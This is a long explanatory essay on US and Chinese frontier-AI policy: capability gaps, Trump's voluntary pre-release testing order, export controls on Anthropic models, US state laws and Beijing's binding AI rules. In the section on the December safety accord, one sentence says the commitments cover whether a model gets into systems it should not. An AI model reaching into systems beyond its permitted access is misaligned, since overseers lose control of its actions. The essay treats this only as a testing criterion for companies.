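# US and Chinese approaches to frontier AI: military adoption, competition, and calls for speed and safety

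## The two governments, their AI industries and the words they use

Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the world's frontier artificial intelligence (AI), the usual term for the most capable general-purpose models that exist at a given time. These models can write software, analyse documents, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little help. Both governments treat them as a source of wealth and military strength, and both have tried to shape how fast the models develop and who gets to use them.

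Officially, both governments want powerful AI that is safe and under human control. Chinese official texts describe the goal as AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", and they pair development with security, a Communist Party formula meaning that the state should plan economic growth and national security together. Neither government has agreed to slow down. Much of the argument between and within them is about restraint, meaning any deliberate limit a state puts on its own development or military use of AI, and whether it would give the other side an advantage.

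### Who decides in Washington

No single US agency runs AI policy. The president sets its direction through executive orders, which bind federal agencies but cannot create new law. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, is the president's main adviser on AI. The investor David Sacks served as White House "AI czar" but had returned to the private sector by July 2026 (The Next Web, 2026).

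The Commerce Department has two of the more important tools. Its Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces export controls, which require a licence to supply advanced chips, chip-making tools or computing power to China. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests frontier models, including Chinese ones. US law requires no licence to build or release a model, so a bad test result has an effect only if the company or another agency acts on it.

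The Treasury has a say over cross-border investment, and its secretary, Scott Bessent, chairs the US side of a new US–China Board of Investment. In DigiChina's May 2026 forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Cory Combs of the research firm Trivium China expects the board to give the Treasury more influence over which technologies count as "sensitive" in practice. Combs adds that the Treasury is less inclined than other agencies to dismiss the economic benefits of Chinese investment.

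The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025) buys AI for the armed forces and decides how they may use it. Congress controls the budget and is the only body that can write national AI law. States can also pass AI laws, and because most of the leading US developers are based in California, a California law can reach most of the industry.

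### Who decides in Beijing

In China, the Communist Party has authority over the state. Xi Jinping leads both, and Party commissions set the policy direction that ministries turn into plans and rules. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the 2017 plan that made AI a national priority. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, writes and enforces the rules for AI services that companies offer to the public. It is also the office of a Party commission that Xi chairs, so it answers directly to the Party.

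China's foreign ministry, under Wang Yi, presents the country's position abroad. After the two presidents met in May 2026, both governments spoke of "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In Washington's account, the phrase meant competition calm enough to produce trade deals. Wang's account also included respect for China's "core interests" and its own path of development.

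China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), belong to the Party. They take their orders from the Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs. The defence ministry commands no troops and mostly handles contacts with foreign militaries.

Opinions in China still differ despite this concentration of power at the top. In the same DigiChina forum, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society described a contest between "security hawks" and "development boosters" over whether Chinese companies should take delivery of an Nvidia chip that Washington had cleared for sale. The AI companies wanted the computing power, and the hawks feared dependence on an American supplier. Lee advised watching actual shipments, volumes and end uses to learn which camp was gaining. Her advice is useful for judging both governments. American disputes tend to surface in lawsuits, hearings and leaks, while Chinese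 ones seldom do, but White House fact sheets and Chinese readouts both show what a government wants people to believe about its intentions.

### Who builds the models, and who pays

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier champions with a Chinese "rotating cast of dozens". The strongest US models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google; Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also compete near the front. The best-known Chinese developers are the start-ups Moonshot AI (Kimi models), DeepSeek and Z.ai (GLM), and the e-commerce group Alibaba (Qwen). Positions change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but had dropped to ninth by mid-September, according to *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026).

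American developers rely mostly on private capital. Investors put $285.9 billion into US AI companies in 2025, more than 20 times the disclosed Chinese figure, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Stanford's researchers warn that the comparison probably understates Chinese spending because it leaves out state-backed funds. Chinese developers draw on state-backed money, the profits of parent companies such as Alibaba, and the stock market. Z.ai raised $558 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to *GLM-5*, an article on the company's flagship model.

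Chinese laboratories earn less from customers. In an October 2026 analysis reported in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence counts more than 1,100 Chinese language models in a price war and thinks the industry may stay unprofitable until 2030. The laboratories are also small. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of US salaries.

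Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most of the top American models are closed, so customers reach them through the company's servers, and the company can refuse or cut off a user. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. In its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI noted that people who run such a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however strong they are.

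### How far apart the best models are

The most recent general measurement runs to December 3, 2026, and comes from the engineer Sebastian Raschka; HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises it in Japanese. The Intelligence Index, a popular measure of AI models from the testing company Artificial Analysis, combines many benchmarks into one score. The company often changes the mix of benchmarks, so scores from different periods do not compare well. Raschka therefore used one frozen version of an index from the same company for every model. For each open-weight release, Raschka counted the days from when a closed model had first reached the same score to when the developer published the weights.

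By this method Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, was 64 days behind when it came out, because it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released about two months earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 by then led by 368 points to 337. Raschka was comparing open models with closed ones, and the result also serves as a US–China comparison only because the best open-weight model was Chinese and the best closed one American. It covers only released models, not those that either country's laboratories keep in-house.

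Other measurements give longer lags. On the Capabilities Index of the research group Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. In spring 2026 CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind and the gap to be widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that Artificial Analysis had found a fairly steady gap. The objection is fair, but DeepSeek also scored lower on CAISI's private tests than in its own technical report, which may mean that public benchmarks overstate the ability of models whose developers train with those benchmarks in mind.

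The lag also depends on the kind of skill. Barry's Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 performed cybersecurity tasks at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated GLM-5.2's lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models.

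Some headlines suggest that the gap between American and Chinese models has almost closed, and others that it is growing fast. Lea's analysis put it at 3% in October, based on LiveBench scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic. A small difference in points can still represent months of work when the leading models are bunched near the top of a test. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported on November 27 that the best American model scored 65 on the current Intelligence Index and the best Chinese model 47, after a change of method that had lowered Chinese models' scores somewhat. The article's "nine months" is a projection of what tighter chip rules and protection against copying might do to the gap. Its figure of six to seven months for the present gap is Epoch's cybersecurity result, which the article treats as a general one.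 For released models in late 2026, the evidence best supports a gap of two to three months on general tests and perhaps six on hacking skills.

The size of the US lead matters politically because some proposals use it to set how much developers can slow down for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies are ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

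### A product, a research tool and a military asset

A trained model is a large file of numbers, and its use depends on who runs it and what instructions they give it. Companies sell access to models, and developers also use them to build their successors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese laboratories have all said that their models speed up their research. Some of the skills that make a model commercially useful also have military value. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps a bank repair its own systems and an intelligence service break into other people's. AISI found that two closed American models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen since it began testing.

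This makes the technology hard to limit. A rule against the military use of a model leaves the skill in the version on sale, and limiting the skill makes the model somewhat less useful to paying customers. Intelligence analysts also have trouble telling what a rival's new data centre is for, since it looks the same from outside whether it serves office workers or code-breakers.

Military uses of AI fall into two groups, decision-support software and autonomous weapons, which public debate often mixes up. Decision-support software sorts information and makes suggestions, and a person then decides what to do. It may read intercepted messages, compare satellite images, rank possible targets or draft a plan of operations. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons defines them as weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".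 A drone that follows a target picked by a soldier does not meet that definition.

So far, frontier models matter mostly for decision support. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported in 2026 that leading Chinese general-purpose models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their energy use and slow responses had kept them from wide deployment. This account is from the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), whose introduction calls the report hostile to China and urges readers to treat it critically.

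Human control, the principle that people make the decisions, seems easiest to check for weapons, because either an operator approves the strike or nobody does. It is harder to check for decision-support systems. An officer who has a few seconds to approve each of several hundred machine recommendations is formally in control but may in practice decide very little. A ban on autonomous weapons would not address this problem.

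### SI and superintelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in the executive branch's official language, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order's text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives SI exactly the meaning that AI already has in US law. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that meaning as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that humans define. SI therefore includes software as ordinary as a spam filter.

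Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually every field, but the US label does not imply that any system has reached that level. Trump said he chose it because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Hindustan Times linked the change to AI's poor public standing, citing a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails. The order does not change existing laws or older documents. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

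The new term also causes confusion about diplomacy. The White House said that Xi had agreed to the term at the September summit, and it named the two countries' new talks the "SI Dialogue", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*. The talks are about AI in general, so a reader who takes the name literally will wrongly think that the two presidents set up negotiations over superhuman machines.

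### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe. The rival cannot be sure the steps are defensive, so it responds with its own. Both can end up less secure than before, even if neither planned to attack.

Lee's account of the Chinese reaction to Mythos fits the pattern. Officials in Beijing at first suspected American hype, or a pretext for shutting China out. They then worried that US companies would develop powerful hacking tools and deny them to China while Chinese telecom and logistics networks stayed exposed. Lee thinks this gave Beijing a reason to support common rules on misuse and crisis communication, but also left it keen to push ahead with its own AI agents.

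### Main dates, 2017 to 2026

- July 2017: China's State Council publishes its AI plan, which aims for world leadership by 2030.
- October 2022: The US Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China.
- August 2023: China's first rules for public generative AI services take effect.
- November 2024: Joe Biden and Xi agree that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
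- January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's main AI order on the day that DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
- July 2025: The White House issues its AI Action Plan; Beijing proposes a global governance plan three days later.
- April 2026: Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview raises alarm about AI hacking in both capitals.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and adopt the phrase "strategic stability".
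- September 2026: Amid calls to slow frontier AI, Trump and Xi agree in Washington on a channel for AI incidents.
- November 2026: The Commerce Department tightens its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies.

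## Washington's voluntary testing order and the case for light regulation

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It creates a voluntary process for developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. Law firms that advised clients on the order emphasized different parts of it. McDermott, in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, called it a notable evolution in the administration's stance, while Lathrop GPM, in *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI*, noted that it also reinforced the old position that regulation must not stifle innovation.

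### The policy before the order

On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. Biden's order was not especially heavy. Adam Conner counts only two main categories of rules on AI and cloud companies in it. His account, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, is critical of the Trump administration and was published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party.

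The AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out the replacement. It presents AI as a race that the United States must win, and its main proposals were to clear away regulation, build data centres faster and sell American AI abroad. It gave testing a modest role. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, CAISI was to lead assessments of models that bear on national security, and regulators were to explore using test results when they apply existing law. Under this approach, which Americans call light regulation, companies cooperate by choice and existing law covers AI as it covers everything else.

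State legislatures did not share this view, and several were writing their own AI laws. Trump wrote in November 2025 that without a single federal standard China would "easily catch us". The following month he signed an order against state AI laws, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It made some federal broadband money conditional on states not enforcing AI laws that the administration found onerous, according to *Trump just released a framework to govern AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, the law firm Pillsbury notes.

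In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state rules on developing AI and on using it for anything otherwise lawful, because an executive order cannot cancel a state law. The proposal would also stop states from punishing developers for other people's illegal use of their models. States would keep their police powers, their zoning rules and control over their own governments' use of AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the proposal to Reason as a "try-first" policy.

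### Mythos and the cancelled signing

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but kept it off general sale, because its ability to find and exploit software flaws could help hackers attack critical infrastructure. The company shared the model with the US government and, through Project Glasswing, with a small group of technology and financial companies whose software many others depend on. Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026) reports that banks were among the institutions that grew alarmed.

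The government had no settled way to respond. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the White House blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos but did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which OpenAI and Britain's AISI had both found to be almost as capable. Kahn called this an ad hoc licensing process for one model.

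The government did test some models. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements they had held since 2024. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments of cyber, biological and chemical risks, including some of unreleased models. But its staff may lack the intelligence agencies' access to classified information or their hacking expertise.

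Officials spent weeks negotiating an order to fill the gap. They disagreed about who should do the testing and how strict it should be. The Commerce Department wanted to keep the lead through CAISI, but the intelligence agencies wanted to lead the testing themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had meanwhile taken charge of much of the response to Mythos. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested the government might review models much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines before sale. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked Hassett on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

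The White House invited the heads of the leading laboratories to a signing on Thursday, May 21. About three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already in the air, Trump called it off. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. David Sacks, the former AI czar, had phoned him that morning, and Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made similar calls. According to press reports, Sacks warned that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Earlier that week Sacks had reportedly indicated he would not oppose the plan.

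Trump signed a revised version twelve days later, though some accounts date the order to May 21, the day of the cancelled ceremony. The main known change is a shorter review window. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days, down from 90 in the May draft. Accounts differ on how much else changed. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* describes the earlier version as stricter, and its source says Sacks negotiated the shorter window, a voluntary framework and a limit to advanced models. The source also says Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, pushed for the ban on mandatory licensing. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, compared the texts and found them nearly identical apart from the window, with the licensing ban already in the May draft. The May 21 telephone call therefore cannot have produced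 the ban, though Sacks may have won it in an earlier round.

### What a developer may do under the order

The order's text, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design the process. It runs as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's code-breaking and cyber-intelligence agency, decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. The decision rests on a classified set of tests of the model's hacking skills.
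2. If the model counts, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who will have the model early, so that they can find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
4. The developer releases the model. The order sets no pass mark and gives no agency a vote on the release.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release to other trusted partners, though press accounts usually describe them as the period before public release. The partners then have the model for a while before the public does, so a company that took every step could hold a model back from the public for longer than 30 days.

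The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cyber-defence agency, CISA) jointly run the process. They only have to consult Commerce, which lost the argument over who should lead, and the order does not mention CAISI. The order's tests cover only hacking, so CAISI still handles biological and chemical risks under its separate agreements.

Government access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure. These matter to developers because a stolen model could be worth billions of dollars to a rival. The order leaves the wording of the conditions to the framework. Under the order's closing provisions, it creates no right enforceable in court, so a company whose secrets leaked would need other legal grounds to sue.

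Clause 3(c) rules out using the section on frontier models to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" that companies would have to meet before building a new model or making it available to others. The clause limits only what officials can do under that section, and a later provision preserves every authority that agencies already hold by law.

Much of the rest of the order concerns the government's own defences. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening their systems, and the Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies share the work of finding software flaws and distributing fixes. CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use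 AI to break into computers.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On June 12, ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used its considerable authority outside the order to restrict access to two Anthropic models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter to Anthropic, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular items. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before it exported or transferred Mythos or its sister model Fable, or gave any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. The law firm called the extension of export controls to models, and to access to them, unprecedented. The public lost access to Fable, which had been on general release.

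On June 26, at officials' request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news", and the company said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*. The same day, the Commerce Department cleared Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations. The department lifted the controls on June 30, the German broadcaster DW reported, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide the next day. GPT-5.6 was cleared for broad release in early July.

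*What Should Be Done* (2026), a June 26 essay from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the order had in reality created an involuntary system of advance approval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress also called the programme voluntary "in name only".

The case for this reading is stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic. The licence requirement on Anthropic rested on export-control law, and Lutnick could have imposed it without Trump's order. OpenAI faced no such legal demand, but it agreed to a request two weeks after the government had cut off a competitor's customers, and that example very likely influenced its decision. Still, the controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks and the limit on GPT-5.6 about two. Nobody has shown that officials made either company change its model's political or other content, a danger that the Center for American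 Progress also raises.

### The reviews since August

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August but declined to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold for a covered model is classified. The framework itself is not, but an official argued that the government need not publicize everything that is unclassified. Officials briefed companies on the framework at a meeting on August 4, and companies that were not invited learned nothing of its contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Their complaint was reasonable because companies cannot plan releases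 around rules they do not know.

One detail did become public, an exemption for lower-cost "open" models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption spares smaller companies the cost of a review. It also leaves out models that nobody can recall after release, for which testing beforehand would do the most for safety.

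The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

The best-documented review is that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the first model that the company rated "critical" for its cyber abilities. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that Altman called the process productive and said that it was not mandatory, "but we of course did it". So companies are at least taking part, but Altman's account does not settle whether the tests are any good, because he is not a neutral judge of an agency whose goodwill OpenAI needs.

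Washington has also used the reviews to get access to new models before its allies. In September, according to Politico's sources, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Britain's AISI until US agencies had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays the report, along with a senior US official's explanation that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which does not quite fit the official's account, though US agencies may have finished testing Astra first. AISI publishes many of its findings, so delaying its access also delays one of the few outside sources of information about these models.

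CAISI, the American testing body, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Garance Burke reported in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told Burke that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this will let politics shape the findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

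The administration has since added a second voluntary arrangement, a safety accord that grew out of Trump's September call for "tremendous self-policing". On December 3 it met the signatories to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. These commitments are more specific than anything in the June order, and they cover not only hacking but also whether a model gets into systems it should not. But the companies choose and pay their own auditors, and as of early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

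### The argument for light regulation

Supporters of light regulation begin with how short the American lead is. If it is two to three months, as Sebastian Raschka's count suggests, a 90-day wait before each release would use up roughly all of it, and a 30-day wait would use up a third to a half. Waits could also pile up. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light rules, pointed to a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, support government reviews but accept that companies that take part will release models later than those that do not. They also doubt that CAISI had the staff to clear such a queue.

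A review delays sales, but a developer can keep training its next model and using the new one in-house while it waits. The measured gap between released American and Chinese models would shrink, but the gap between what the two countries' laboratories can build would not necessarily do so. The delay still matters commercially. Stratfor warned that release limits could slow US innovation and help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad. Foreign customers who lost Fable in June learned that Washington can cut them off from an American model at short notice, which nobody can do to a company running a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines.

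Another argument for light regulation does not depend on competition with China. A government that can ask to see a model before release can ask for other things too, and companies that depend on its goodwill will find it hard to refuse. Thierer told Lennett that open-ended orders of this kind invite officials to extend their control from security to other aspects of AI, including content. Officials who help pick the trusted partners can also favour some companies over others, and because the test is classified, companies that are passed over cannot check why. The Center for American Progress, which wants more regulation, describes much the same danger with a hypothetical president who gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats.

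I think the worry that voluntary rules could become compulsory is also reasonable. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* welcomes the order because a workable mandatory system would need a government test of when a model crosses a dangerous threshold, and Sacks feared the order for the same reason.

### Objections, and what the state laws add

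Frazier and Rozenshtein made the most direct reply on May 26, a week before the signing, arguing that refusing to write rules does not keep the government out. They predicted that without an orderly process, officials would get access through back channels on terms set case by case, and a White House under pressure would improvise when a dangerous model appeared. They also expected uncertainty to make large companies slower to adopt new models. The June controls on Anthropic came close to what they had predicted, although by then Trump had signed the order and officials were still writing the framework. That month, Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter called the result a "shadow AI policy", which shapes the industry without spelling out rules.

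This reply does not fully answer Thierer, since the order did not prevent the improvising either. But the reply weakens the claim that the United States was choosing between regulation and no regulation. The government intervened unpredictably, and companies might have lost less time under published rules with deadlines and a right of appeal.

State laws offer some evidence on whether legal requirements slow companies down. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*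 (2026). An Illinois law goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

In the eleven months since SB 53 took effect, Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly released frontier models from California and kept their lead over Chinese developers. Nothing suggests that the law prevented a release. This is good evidence against the claim that any state rule would let China catch up, but it is little evidence about the effects of heavier rules. SB 53 mostly requires documents and reports, which cost a company with billions in revenue very little, and developers do not need permission to release a model. The New York law has not yet been tested. The federal government's complaint about a patchwork of state laws has some merit, because a developer may soon have to report the same incident to several states on different deadlines.

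Chinese companies that offer generative AI to the public must follow binding rules, but the argument about China also assumes that Beijing leaves its own companies alone.

Trump's supporters also disagree among themselves. Days before the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies urged the president to make the testing and approval of powerful models compulsory. Kahn reported that a poll of Republican voters for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, found that 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to be able to block dangerous ones. The poll should be treated with some caution because it was done for an advocacy group and neither question mentioned a drawback such as losing ground to China. Even so, majorities that large help explain why an administration full of opponents of regulation signed the order.

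### Trump's November statements and the new Congress

In November 2026 Trump discussed guardrails again in an interview with CBS's *60 Minutes* and a speech at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and opposed "globalist regulation". His opposition to international rules did not mean he would leave American companies alone, as the June controls had shown and the December accord would show again.

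Congress has not yet passed a general law on frontier AI. Altman, who called for a basic framework in 2023 testimony, blames the delay partly on how fast the technology changes. A bipartisan draft from June would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws, and lawmakers have also introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Draft legislation to give the testing centre a permanent legal basis has not passed.

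Democrats won both houses in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. The quickest change will probably be in what the public learns. Committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and senators had already asked the administration for details of the secret framework. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Passing laws will be harder, because Trump can veto them and an override takes two-thirds of each house.

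A bargain is possible because each side wants something that only a statute can provide. The White House and much of the industry want Congress to override state laws, and many Democrats want binding duties on developers. The Center for American Progress proposes one element of such a law, which would let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overturn the restriction. This would give the government more formal authority than the June order did, though less freedom to act than it took with Anthropic ten days later.

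## Beijing's rules for safe and controllable AI

In a Fox News interview published on September 11, 2026, Trump dismissed the idea that China limits its AI companies. He said that "China doesn't have guardrails", that "President Xi is the guardrail" and that people there can do anything, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*.

This is wrong as a description of Chinese law. In *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026) counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI and calls them the most extensive and burdensome in the world. Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. But the regulations mostly cover the content AI services produce and how those services treat their users. Trump was closer to right about hacking, the danger that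 prompted his June order, because Chinese regulators do not yet require developers to test for it before release.

### What "controllable" means

Xi used the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" in April 2025 at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders. He said AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep it under control. He also wanted China to develop its own advanced chips and basic software, so that the underlying technology would be "independent and controllable".

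The speech used "controllable" for two different aims. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that the word appears throughout Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology over foreign. Since 2024, official texts have added another meaning, that people should be able to stop an AI system. Readers usually have to infer the meaning from the subject. The word tends to mean independence from American suppliers in a passage on chips, and keeping output within political limits in a passage on chatbots.

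Government policy makes the other formula, development and security, easier to understand. The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims to put AI into nearly every industry and public service. The targets are for more than 70% of the country to use AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. (Agents are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.) Security is one of the plan's supporting measures. In December 2026 the industry ministry said that over 30% of large industrial companies already used AI, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026) reported.

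The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 continues the programme. At a November 3 press conference on the plan, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, said it would let applications drive innovation, starting with mining, work at height and disaster relief, according to Xinhua's review of AI news in November (2026). The commission also promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law. Caixin (2026) noted the next day that China still has no such law.

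The fullest official account of the risks is the non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). When version 2.0 came out in September 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) replaced it a year later. One sentence in its opening principles gives development and security equal weight but also makes innovation the "first priority", so officials have some freedom to decide which comes first in a given case. AI Plus suggests that they will usually choose development as long as nothing threatens public order or the Party.

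### The binding rules

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that studies AI safety, describes Chinese policy in *AI Policy in China* as layers that run from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that new regulations add to the old ones rather than replace them, so a single product can fall under several at once. The last row of the table covers a policy on agents, which a mandatory standard is meant to back up.

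| Rule | Date | Main demands | Who enforces it | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation | In force March 2022 | File the algorithm with the regulator; explain it to users | CAC with the industry, police and market regulators | Content, consumer harm |
| Deep synthesis (deepfakes) | In force January 2023 | Label synthetic media; verify users' identities | CAC, industry ministry, police | Content, deception |
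| Generative AI | In force August 2023 | Lawful training data; content moderation; filing before launch | CAC with other ministries | Content |
| Labelling | In force September 2025 | Visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content | CAC, industry ministry, police, broadcasting regulator | Deception |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | State support for AI research and risk monitoring | CAC, industry ministry, police | Network security |
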